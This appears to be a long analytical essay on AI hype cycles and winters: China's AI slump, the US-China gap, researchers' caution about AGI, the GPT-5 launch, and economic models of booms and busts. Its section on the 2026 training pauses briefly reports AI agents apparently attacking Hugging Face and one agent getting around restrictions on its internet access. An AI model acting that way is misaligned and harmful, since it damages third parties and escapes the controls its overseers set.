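At a conference that August, an investment director said that even companies with excellent technology had trouble raising money and selling products. Another speaker advised startups to fit their plans to government policy, because subsidies could approach $1 million after a year of operation. These are opinions from people in the industry and don't show how far total investment fell, but they resemble the complaints about expert systems thirty years earlier.

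The slump provides little evidence about research. Chinese companies developed large language models in the next few years, so the slump did not end the field. The American company OpenAI did so first, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, but the United States was already ahead before the slump.

Some writers think China is more exposed to a bust than the United States. The Next Web's *Here’s why the US continues to beat China in the AI race* (2021) argued that American technology giants could afford research that led nowhere, while Chinese companies had thinner profits and depended too heavily on deep learning. It said heavy state investment might end in an AI winter if deep learning reached its limits. The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era* described a repeated pattern in which a copied breakthrough attracts mass investment and then ends in fraud, waste and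 a burst bubble.

The prediction has failed so far because deep learning kept improving. China's investment in industrial robots is also a good counterexample to the idea that such booms always end badly. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese factories had more than 2 million robots by 2025 and that domestic manufacturers had outsold foreign ones in China for two years.

The United States may now have more to lose than China if confidence in AI falls. According to openDemocracy, five American technology companies expect to spend $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and some economists attribute as much as 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. A loss of confidence would directly reduce that spending. China's government could keep paying through a slump unless it also lost confidence. Tan complained that Chinese investors and local governments rushed in together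 and could leave just as fast.

### The gap in 2026

American companies still have the strongest models, though Chinese ones are close enough to worry them. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading startups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The openDemocracy essayist, who visited China later that year, thought the country was about a year behind in both technology and hype.

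Both estimates are informed impressions. Test scores would be more precise, but they cover only models that outsiders can use. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, one of the startups, said at the conference that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many of their best models private. He and his colleagues had some reason to be gloomy in public, since they want more computing power and less pressure to deliver products. Still, company scientists rarely gain much by saying publicly that they will probably lose.

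They mainly blamed a lack of computing power. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had between 10 and 100 times as much as Chinese companies, which used most of theirs to serve customers. Serving customers widens the gap in computing power left for research. Suppose an American company has 100 units and uses half for research, while a Chinese company has 10 and needs 8 for its customers. The American company has 10 times as much computing power in total but 25 times as much for research.

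American export controls are part of the cause. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which lacks the machines to make comparable ones. The controls also gave Chinese engineers a strong incentive to economize. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it had trained a leading model for $5.6 million on about 2,000 chips of a weaker type that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, American companies can copy its efficient methods and use them on far more chips.

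Earlier controls had also encouraged Chinese engineers to build their own technology. In 1991 the United States stopped selling self-guided factory vehicles to a car plant in Shenyang, and two years later Jiang's institute supplied a Chinese one. Advanced chips are much harder to replace. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) still describes computing power as a real constraint, though one that Chinese companies have found ways to work around.

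The United States also has the advantage in money and people. Recorded Future, a security research company, judged in 2025 that China's government probably spent more on AI than American federal and state governments, but that private investment was vastly larger in the United States. It thought Chinese regulation slowed products for the public but not the most advanced research. It also expected immigration to help the United States keep an advantage in talent, though a shrinking one.

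Open publication let Chinese companies start from American methods and software, and it later spread Chinese models around the world. It also reduces the advantage a country gains by persisting with an unpopular idea, because the country can't keep the results to itself for long. This may be changing, since American companies keep their strongest models closed and, according to the Asia Society, reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese models.

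These causes explain the gap well enough without reference to past disappointments. They could in principle hide a small Chinese advantage from missing the winters, but the people best placed to notice one describe the opposite problem. Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist, was among the more hopeful speakers in Beijing and thought the world's leading AI company could soon be Chinese. But he said Chinese researchers, though skilled at getting the most out of a few chips, still lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

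## Large language models and the memory of earlier failures

The leading American AI companies now say they want to build machines with general intelligence. A generation ago, most American researchers avoided saying so, partly because of the earlier busts. If that caution slowed research, the companies that dropped it should have gained an advantage. In August 2025, a large language model disappointed many of its users, and the response shows how the field now reacts to such setbacks.

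### The goal researchers stopped mentioning

The founders of AI wanted programs that could solve as wide a range of problems as people can. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had turned instead to "performance programs", each very good at one narrow task. He thought researchers were about to return to the general goal, and that the new general programs would use the specialized ones as tools. In a 2005 essay he proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

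Nilsson blamed the narrowing partly on a concern for respectability. The programmer Santilli reproduces a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Nilsson imitates his cautious colleagues: "let us not risk losing our respectability". As a result, Nilsson said, researchers worked more on aids to human thought and less on human-level intelligence. Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston expressed similar views. Nilsson and the other three had built their careers on the original goal, so they might have regretted its decline whatever the cause.

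Some younger researchers give the same account. AAAI (2025), a report by 24 experienced researchers, says that the field learned from the AI winters to be careful and to avoid speculating about the future, which it left to philosophers such as Bostrom. The report also suggests that researchers' expectations were too low. It says that even five years earlier, most of them would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behavior with plain English statements, as companies now do.

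Brooks (2018) disagrees. He thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for the field's first sixty years, and they narrowed their work because the problems were hard. This is hard to reconcile with his 1991 complaint that colleagues no longer talked about the whole of human intelligence. But students may have entered the field with that goal and then worked on whatever they could finish and publish. If so, the winters changed what researchers said more than what they hoped for.

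DARPA was still ambitious about AI in the 2000s, when it funded CALO, an office assistant meant to combine learning, language, reasoning and planning. The project had more than thirty participants from universities and companies, and DARPA wanted it to bring the separate branches of AI back together. The voice assistant Siri, which Apple later bought, came out of this work. CALO is a counterexample to Goertzel's claim that American funders had a "chip" on their shoulder about AI.

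Narrow research also produced much of what large language models needed. IBM's speech group used a language model only to choose between strings of words that sounded alike. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and tested it mainly on translation. Neither group had to aim at general intelligence, so avoiding that goal probably did little to delay the main ideas, though it may have delayed heavy spending on scaling them up.

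### Expecting another crash

Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, interviewed twelve researchers in Britain, Canada and the United States during the deep learning boom. Each interview lasted about half an hour, and interviewees suggested others to interview. Work stresses that the sample is not representative.

Most of the researchers thought the boom in company hiring was temporary and that many of their colleagues would eventually return to universities. Ten years later, this has not happened on a large scale. One older academic, who had been through an earlier crash, wondered how to "soften the landing" this time. Another researcher compared neural networks to a hammer that people were using on everything, although "most things are not nails".

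Interview-based work traces the dislike of AI hype back to at least the 1980s and attributes it to the fear that high expectations lead to disappointment and then to an AI winter. This explanation comes from earlier literature, not from the interviews. The interviews show that researchers expected a downturn, but not that they avoided ambitious projects because of it.

Work describes a survey from around 1990 in which two scholars asked more than 700 neural network researchers why they had chosen the subject. Those who had joined before the hype were more likely to mention the subject's intellectual appeal, while those who joined during it gave more weight to recent successes, available funding and financial rewards. A bust would presumably drive out more of those who joined during the hype, leaving a smaller but more committed field.

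Warnings based on past AI winters have a poor record so far. In 2008 Hendler warned of a possible new winter in the 2010s, the decade in which deep learning came to dominate the field. In 2025 Wilson used Hendler's account to advise language researchers on talking to journalists. He thinks modest claims harm the field little compared with a sudden collapse of interest, though he admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change public opinion. He suggests pointing to quiet successes, such as spam filters and searchable copies of old books. His advice is about what researchers promise, so they could follow it without making their research less ambitious.

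### Did DeepMind and OpenAI gain by naming the goal?

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, both set out to build AGI. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put people on the "lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010 the founders met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that people had thought his company was insane to announce this goal.

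If these memories are accurate, few serious competitors were pursuing the goal. A company that declared it as its aim could attract researchers who found university work too narrow, and rich individuals who wanted to fund something more ambitious than a better product. The investor Peter Thiel backed DeepMind early, and OpenAI's first supporters pledged $1 billion, although much of that money never arrived.

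But recruits had other reasons to join DeepMind, and a young researcher could have come for the computers and the salary without caring about AGI. Work cites a 2016 estimate that DeepMind employed at least 144 researchers, 65% hired directly from academia. Google had bought the company two years earlier for between $400 million and $600 million. One of Work's interviewees said that some research with very large datasets was possible only in industry. Half of the interviewees mentioned the shortage of university posts.

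Naming general intelligence as the goal may have mattered more for deciding what to fund. OpenAI enlarged its language models before anyone knew how well they would sell, which made more sense for a company seeking general intelligence than for one seeking a better translator. But the goal was not enough. DeepMind shared it, and its parent company had invented the transformer, but OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot.

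The founders' accounts are also a biased sample, because people seldom ask unsuccessful founders for theirs. Legg had earlier worked for Goertzel at Webmind, a startup with similar ambitions that went bankrupt in 2001. Vicarious, a California company founded in the same year as DeepMind, also aimed at human-level AI. It later turned to robotics, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. The founders of Webmind and Vicarious ignored the same skepticism. Successful founders also have a reason to exaggerate the ridicule they faced, since it makes them look braver.

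Both winners drew on the groups that had kept working on neural networks when funding was scarce. Legg did his doctorate at the Lugano institute where Schmidhuber worked, and Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, helped found OpenAI. The companies' advantage therefore came partly from inherited expertise. They also started in Britain and the United States, the countries with the best-known AI winters. A community that had been through the winters could still ignore the skepticism, as long as a few people within it had private money.

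### What researchers doubted in 2025

AAAI also surveyed 475 people for its report, about 20% of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report describes systems that struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured memory of past events. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models.

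The respondents also had doubts about the goal itself. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This could equally reflect fear that AGI would work or doubt that it will. Inside Telecom's *We’re Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say*, a weaker source, reports that 79% thought public opinion did not match AI's capabilities, and that 90% thought the mismatch affected research.

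Professional interest may explain some of the skepticism. Slightly more than half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. About 62% thought symbolic methods would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning. People who have spent years on these methods may understand their value better than others do, but they would also like the methods to be important.

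#### Marcus and the need for rules

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well only on cases similar to their training examples. In one of his experiments, a simple network learned to copy binary numbers that all ended in 0, such as 1010. A person who sees these examples will usually copy 1111 correctly. The network gave 1110, because no example had trained it to output 1 as the last digit.

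Marcus concludes that a network needs a symbolic part that can apply a rule to any input. Modern networks are much larger and have learned many rules that his small ones could not. But their developers also let them write and run computer programs, which are symbolic. Marcus can count this as support for combining networks with symbolic methods, while his opponents can reply that the choice of program still comes from a network. His 2022 claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall" has held up much less well than his argument for combining the two.

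#### LeCun and the limits of text

Yann LeCun has a different objection. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the probability that an answer of *n* pieces stays on course is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37% chance of staying on course, and an answer of 1,000 pieces has almost none. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the model can't recover from an error. If the model notices and corrects 99 errors out of 100, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the longer answer has a 90% chance of staying on course. Since 2024 companies have trained models to work through problems at length and check their steps, so LeCun's formula describes these models less well than it described earlier ones.

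LeCun's other argument concerns data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, around 50 times the training data of a large language model when LeCun made the comparison. He thinks much of what people know about the physical world never gets written down. The AAAI panel's chapter on robots similarly argues that a program that only reads or watches cannot learn how to act, whereas a robot can test causes and effects by trying things.

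The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because most of what the eyes receive is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth still become intelligent. LeCun proposes training networks to predict what will happen in an abstract description of a scene, without predicting every detail. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on this idea. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy still quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

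These doubts do not necessarily come from the AI winters. LeCun persisted with neural networks when most of his colleagues had given up on them, so his doubts are probably not inherited from that period. The AAAI respondents' skepticism, whatever its cause, did not stop companies from building larger models. In the 1970s, neural network researchers depended on a few public sponsors, and that much doubt within the field could have left them with little money.

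### The disappointment of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users found it only a modest improvement, or disliked its colder tone. They also protested when OpenAI removed an older model, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 made its answers worse.

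Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport considered whether AI might not get much better. Altman told reporters that month that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. If disappointment quickly slows research, spending should have fallen or progress should have slowed over the following year.

One way to check progress is the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so Epoch can compare models that took different tests. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about halfway up that test's scale, and a stronger model should score higher. The index's points have no natural meaning, so only the differences between index scores matter.

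| Model | Released | Index score | Approximate rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch estimates that the best models' scores on the index have risen 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The improvement from o1 to GPT-5 was a little slower, so GPT-5's critics had some basis for their complaint, though a comparison of two models is less reliable than a trend. Over the next thirteen months the best score rose at about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate.

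Models also became able to complete longer tasks. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. GPT-5 could complete tasks of around three hours about half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, that length was at least 16 hours. This makes it harder to treat long-term planning as a fixed limit of these models, although most of METR's tasks involve software.

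Spending rose too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers and equipment, and planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results.

GPT-5 is nevertheless a mild test. The complaints lasted weeks, and many were about the product's tone or its launch rather than what the model could do. Research on other technologies has found that disappointment at one level does not always lead to a withdrawal of support at others, which fits this case. Companies had also committed much of the money before August 2025, so a loss of confidence might have taken more than a year to show. The episode is good evidence that a weak product launch no longer causes an AI winter, but it is little guide to what several years of stalled progress would do.

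### Were experts too cautious?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One would expect this kind of error if earlier failures had made the field too cautious.

The institute's forecasts of AGI suggest another explanation, a general habit of expecting change to be slow. In a survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters usually haven't spent their careers in AI, so they should have less professional memory of the winters, but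 their median date was only three years earlier. They may have read the same history, but it is more likely that both groups share the habit of expecting slow change, which has served forecasters well in most fields.

Experts who underestimated benchmark scores may still be right about AGI, because a system can pass difficult tests long before it can do everything a profession requires. They have already proved too cautious about the next few years, but it is too early to tell whether they are also too cautious about 2050.

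### Why a bust might do less damage now

AI companies now sell products that many people use. OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, grew from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 and, according to press reports, more than $40 billion by August 2026. The whole expert-systems market of the 1980s was worth roughly $400 million. Revenue is not profit, and models are expensive to train and run. But customers who use a model every day can judge it for themselves, so a report like ALPAC's would do less damage.

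The money also comes from more places. American AI research once depended heavily on ARPA, but several giant companies, private investors and competing governments now fund it. One of Work's interviewees already thought in 2016 that corporate money far exceeded anything the military might spend. If one sponsor leaves, researchers can turn to another, unless the sponsors all lose confidence together. Investors watch one another closely, which is why a fall in one company's shares often spreads to its rivals.

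Tests give sponsors another reason to keep funding research, as they did in DARPA's speech program. But tests have become less trustworthy, because a language model's training data may include the questions if they were on the web. In the AAAI survey, 75% of those who answered agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems was slowing research, and 8% disagreed. A steady rise in scores could hide weaknesses that customers discover later.

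### Why it might do more

Some of the new data centers depend on borrowed money. In 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing, most of it debt, with the investment firm Blue Owl for a data center in Louisiana. Borrowing makes a disappointment more dangerous even if the technology keeps earning money. A data center might bring in $12 million a year after running costs. If customers spend less and this falls to $9 million, an owner without debt still makes a profit, but an owner who owes lenders $10 million a year loses $1 million and may have to sell the building or stop paying.

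A crash of this kind could affect research quickly because so much research happens in companies. The AAAI report notes that universities do not develop the leading models because of the models' scale and cost. Jobs in company laboratories are also less secure than they look. One of Work's interviewees had belonged to a group of machine learning "superstars" with great freedom and plenty of money, until their employer laid off the entire group and the interviewee went back to a university. After a general crash, universities might not have enough posts for everyone who wanted to return.

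The field also relies heavily on one approach. In the late 1980s, researchers who gave up on expert systems could turn to probability or neural networks, which others had kept developing. AAAI describes formal reasoning as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI, though it adds that the research is still active. If large language models reached a limit, the alternatives might have too few trained people to grow quickly. LeCun's company and the remaining groups working on symbolic methods keep some alternatives in development, but their funding is small compared with what goes into language models.

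But a crash could help some researchers. Owners in financial trouble would rent out their chips cheaply, and university groups could run experiments they can't afford now. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the benefit would be brief compared with that of a bankrupt railway, whose tracks remain useful for decades.

### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies chose to pause some of their research. OpenAI found in July that its agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It later paused one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported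 that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

This had the opposite cause from earlier AI winters, though it might look like the start of one on a chart of training runs. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports criticized AI for doing too little, whereas these companies were worried by what their models had managed to do. Investors also did not treat AI as a failed technology. In late September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

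The pauses could still slow research, especially if another accident leads governments to make them compulsory. The closest precedent among the earlier cases is the Mansfield Amendment, which was also unrelated to whether the research was succeeding.

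## What models and statistical studies add

Models and statistical studies can come a little closer than case histories to showing what a disappointment changed. A modeler can remove one cause and keep the others, although the result then depends on the model's assumptions. A statistician can compare many fields that suffered a shock with similar fields that didn't. Most of this work isn't about AI, so the hard part is deciding how much of it applies to AI.

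### Can a late starter overtake the leader?

The idea that China or South Korea might gain from missing a bust resembles an older idea in economics, that a country can be so good at one technology that it misses the next. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models this mathematically. One of its examples is the Dutch, who led Europe in shipping, banking and trade in the eighteenth century and took little interest in cotton spinning, which the poorer English took up instead.

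The model has two countries, Britain and the United States, with equal numbers of workers. Both can grow food equally well or make manufactured goods. Manufacturing workers become more productive with experience, but the gains shrink as a technology matures. Every firm in a country benefits from that country's experience, and firms abroad do not. Overtaking then happens in five steps:

1. Britain starts with a large lead in manufacturing, so it makes all the manufactured goods and America grows the food. If people spend a share *μ* of their income on manufactured goods, and *μ* is more than half, British wages are *μ*/(1 − *μ*) times American wages.
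2. A new technology appears. It is better than the old one for anyone with equal experience of both, but the British have experience only of the old one. They would produce less by switching, so they don't.
3. American firms pay lower wages, so they can make a profit with the new technology even while they produce less per worker than the British.
4. The Americans learn quickly, because their technology is young. The British improve slowly, because theirs is mature. In time the Americans overtake them.
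5. If the American lead becomes large enough, the countries swap places, and Britain could overtake America when the next technology arrives.

Suppose people spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods, so British wages are 1.5 times American ones. A British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology, and a beginner in either country makes 8 with the new one. If the American daily wage is 1, a unit costs 1.5/10 = 0.15 in Britain with the old technology and 1/8 = 0.125 in America with the new one, so the Americans adopt the new technology. If a beginner could make only 6 units, the American cost would be about 0.167 and nobody would adopt it.

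Each British firm does better by waiting, because a firm that switched early would bear the cost of learning while its competitors shared the benefit. A well-informed government could pay the firms to switch.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for their result:

- The wage gap between the countries is large.
- The new technology looks unproductive to people who are experienced in the old one.
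- Experience with the old technology doesn't help much with the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive.

Neural networks met the second and fourth conditions for much of their history. The first is harder to apply because labor is the only input in the model, while AI research also needs computers, which cost a poor country at least as much as a rich one. Goertzel did count cheap skilled labor among China's advantages, but if wages make up a fifth of a project's cost, halving them saves only 10%. The third condition is also doubtful, because people who had built expert systems already knew how to program and often had access to good computers.

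The assumption that experience stays within a country is partly realistic. Brezis and colleagues argue that people pass on much practical knowledge face to face, and this was probably true of the tricks for training neural networks. But the groups that knew those tricks best were mostly in North America and Europe, not in countries new to AI.

A bigger problem with using the model to support Goertzel is that a bust should make the leader readier to switch technologies. The leader in the model falls behind because its old technology works well, and a bust makes the old technology look worse. If the British worker in the example turned out to make only 7 units a day with the old technology, British firms would adopt the new one immediately. By this logic, the expert-systems crash should have made Americans quicker to try neural networks than people in countries that had no crash.

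The model supports Goertzel's case only if the leader, but not the follower, is disappointed with the *new* technology, as American AI researchers were with neural networks in the 1960s. Even then, it shows only that overtaking is possible. Brezis and colleagues did not test the model statistically, and their suggestion that Japan might be overtaking the United States turned out to be wrong.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

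A bust might also help research by reducing the influence of the people who decide which ideas are respectable. Critics of *Perceptrons* say Minsky and Papert played that role. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a related idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

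Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that a star scientist had led in the last five years of life, used a search program to find other papers on the same topic, and treated the group as a small subfield. They compared 3,076 subfields whose star had died with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive.

The comparison matters because subfields tend to decline with age anyway. Suppose a subfield goes from 10 papers a year to 9 after its star scientist dies, while similar subfields go from 10 to 8. The first subfield then has one more paper a year than we would expect from the others, even though the death would look harmful if we saw only that subfield.

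After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase outweighed the fall. Total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American sponsor of medical research, moved in much the same way.

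The clearer effect was on the kind of work people did. The table shows the change in the number of papers by non-collaborators, grouped by how often other scientists later cited those papers.

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in number of papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Between the top 25% and the top 5% | +13% |
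| Between the top 5% and the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are indistinguishable from zero, so the extra papers were mostly influential ones. Newcomers to the subfield usually wrote them, rather than the star's old rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research and on ideas from outside. They rarely overturned accepted views.

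The reason outsiders had stayed away is less clear. Only three of the 452 scientists had sat on grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but by only about 4% after the others died. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders didn't want to take on a famous expert. Papers by non-collaborators showed no sign of increasing where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues point out that these comparisons show correlations, not causes.

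"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" also warns against applying its results to sciences with a different structure. AI in the 1970s resembled the subfields it studied in that a small circle of people, at MIT and Stanford, wrote the textbooks and trained many of the next generation. But when a scientist dies, the sponsors remain and newcomers can win the grants, whereas a bust takes away funding as well as people.

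Rosenblatt's death illustrates the difference. Newcomers did not take over his work on perceptrons in large numbers, because much of the funding had already gone. One case can't refute an average over thousands of subfields, but this one suggests that the fall of a dominant school helps only if someone is still willing to fund the alternatives.

### Fuel cells after the hype

Fuel cells allow a more direct look at disappointment. They produce electricity from a fuel such as hydrogen without burning it, and around 2000 many people expected them to power cars and heat homes. Press coverage in German-speaking countries peaked in 2001, when the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung alone ran 120 articles on the technology, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Expectations for stationary fuel cells, the kind meant for buildings and power plants, then fell sharply.

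Most development work on stationary fuel cells continued, although some projects failed. In 2002, for example, Siemens and several utilities gave up a plant that was to combine a fuel cell with a small gas turbine, because nobody sold a suitable turbine. One-off conferences peaked in 2002 and then declined somewhat, rather like attendance at AI conferences after 1986, while regular conference series continued. The European Union increased its support from 2003, with an extra €2.8 billion for two hydrogen and fuel cell projects between 2005 and 2015.

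There are two likely reasons. People lowered their expectations of the technology but kept their broader hopes, such as for a hydrogen economy, which still justified the work. The hype had also left behind public programs, conference series and other arrangements that didn't depend on newspaper coverage. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), a study of hydrogen, likewise concludes that most of the damage occurred where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

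Bakker and Budde describe a less encouraging case in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*. After ten years of hype, a hydrogen community found it hard to raise research money, especially from private sources, and its members blamed their own earlier promises. In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) found that organizations reacted differently to the same cycle, so a general loss of enthusiasm doesn't reliably predict what a particular laboratory or company will do.

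The point about institutions fits AI well, since university posts and required courses survived the crash of 1987 better than DARPA's projects did. The point about broader hopes fits less well, because disappointment with fuel cells left the case for cleaner energy intact, whereas Lighthill attacked the idea of a general science of machine intelligence, and many later researchers stopped mentioning it. AI may therefore have suffered more than stationary fuel cells did. The fuel cell record also covers only a few years and measures activity, so it doesn't show whether the technology improved as fast as it would have without the hype.

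### Is the hype cycle a regular pattern?

Gartner's curve suggests that every technology goes through the same cycle. If so, researchers could wait out a bust with some confidence. But the curve is hard to test because its vertical axis has no agreed meaning. Some versions label it "visibility" without defining the term. Newspaper articles, investment and patents can rise and fall at different times, so someone looking for the curve may find it in one measure even if the others don't follow it.

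*On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars with fuel cell cars and finds that the shape of the hype cycle probably depends on how complex the technology is. Hybrids can use ordinary filling stations, but fuel cell cars can't be used until someone builds hydrogen stations, so their makers have a strong incentive to raise expectations. AI companies that need others to finance data centers and power plants now have a similar incentive, which the makers of early AI programs mostly lacked.

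Technologies can also go through the hype cycle more than once. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen give neural networks and software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as examples. They add that existing research explains little about how excitement about a technology interacts with its technical maturity. This is a serious gap, because we would need to understand that interaction to know how hype affects the pace of research. The hype cycle is a reasonable description of how excitement often behaves, but it can't be used to predict whether a trough will be followed by a recovery, another bubble or the end of the technology.

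### A mathematical model of an AI winter

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, published in February, try to show how busts could arise from investment alone, without a damning report or a change of government. They model ten technologies, each linked to about five related ones. For each technology, the model tracks supply *x*, demand *y*, investment *z*, and the capacity of the market *u*, which limits how far demand can grow. These change over time as follows:

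- Change in supply = *bz* − *dx*
- Change in demand = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*
- Change in investment = *αxy* − *cz*
- Capacity grows at a rate set by *σ* when demand for related technologies is higher than demand for this one, and it never shrinks.

The term *αxy* represents supply meeting demand, or roughly sales. Sales use up demand and attract investment, which increases supply until most of the demand is satisfied. Sales then fall, investment dries up and supply shrinks. Meanwhile demand recovers in a market that has grown larger, so the next boom and bust are usually bigger.

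For a single technology with a capacity of 100, the outcome depends on *α*. Below 0.001, investment is too weak to sustain any supply. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down, and above that it cycles forever. Links between technologies make the market less stable. With *α* at only 0.001, the network settles down if *σ* is 0.001, but if *σ* is 0.005 it goes through irregular booms and busts until demand collapses to zero. In this unstable range, two runs that start with slightly different demand diverge widely, so even someone who knew the right equations could not predict the date of a bust far in advance.

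Roman and Bertolotti's model rests almost entirely on assumptions. They chose its values to illustrate typical behavior and did not estimate them from data. They compare the general shape of its curves with trends in computer chips and language models, and with 6.1 million transactions in NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) from 2017 to 2021. They do not fit the model to data from the AI winters, and they make the comparison with the 1980s only in words, citing heavy investment, research concentrated in a few places, and dependence on symbolic AI. They conclude that a new winter is plausible but not inevitable, and that the model can't predict its timing or severity. That seems fair, though many different models could also produce booms and busts.

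Roman and Bertolotti recommend slowing investment, sharing knowledge more openly, and spending public money on basic research during busts. The second recommendation is awkward because faster diffusion between technologies is one cause of busts in their full model. Faster diffusion prolongs growth only in a simpler version without investment. They reply that open standards also stop a few technologies from becoming hubs, which makes the network more stable. Without estimates from real data, we can't tell which effect would be stronger.

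The model's main weakness for studying research is that market capacity never shrinks, so a bust can't leave a lasting belief that the technology has less potential. Such a belief is how skepticism is supposed to cause harm. The full model also includes no researchers and no choice between good and bad approaches. It may help explain why investors leave, but not how much their leaving delays a discovery.

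### Counting papers through a winter

Publication counts at least come from the period in question. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen searched for the phrase "software agents" in Google Scholar and in Google's collection of books. Their figures cover 1995 to 2010, the period that the illustrations they combined show as an AI winter.

| Period | Google Scholar results | Frequency in books (1990–94 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
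| 1985–89 | 39 | 0.2 |
| 1990–94 | 463 | 1 |
| 1995–99 | 6,320 | 6 |
| 2000–04 | 15,700 | 9 |
| 2005–09 | 16,700 | 8 |
| 2010–14 | 16,300 | 5 |
| 2015–19 | 15,400 | 4 |

Between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, the number of academic results grew 34-fold. Some of that growth came from more publishing and broader indexing by Google. But the frequency in books, which is adjusted for the amount of text published, also grew ninefold. So at least one branch of AI was thriving during the supposed winter.

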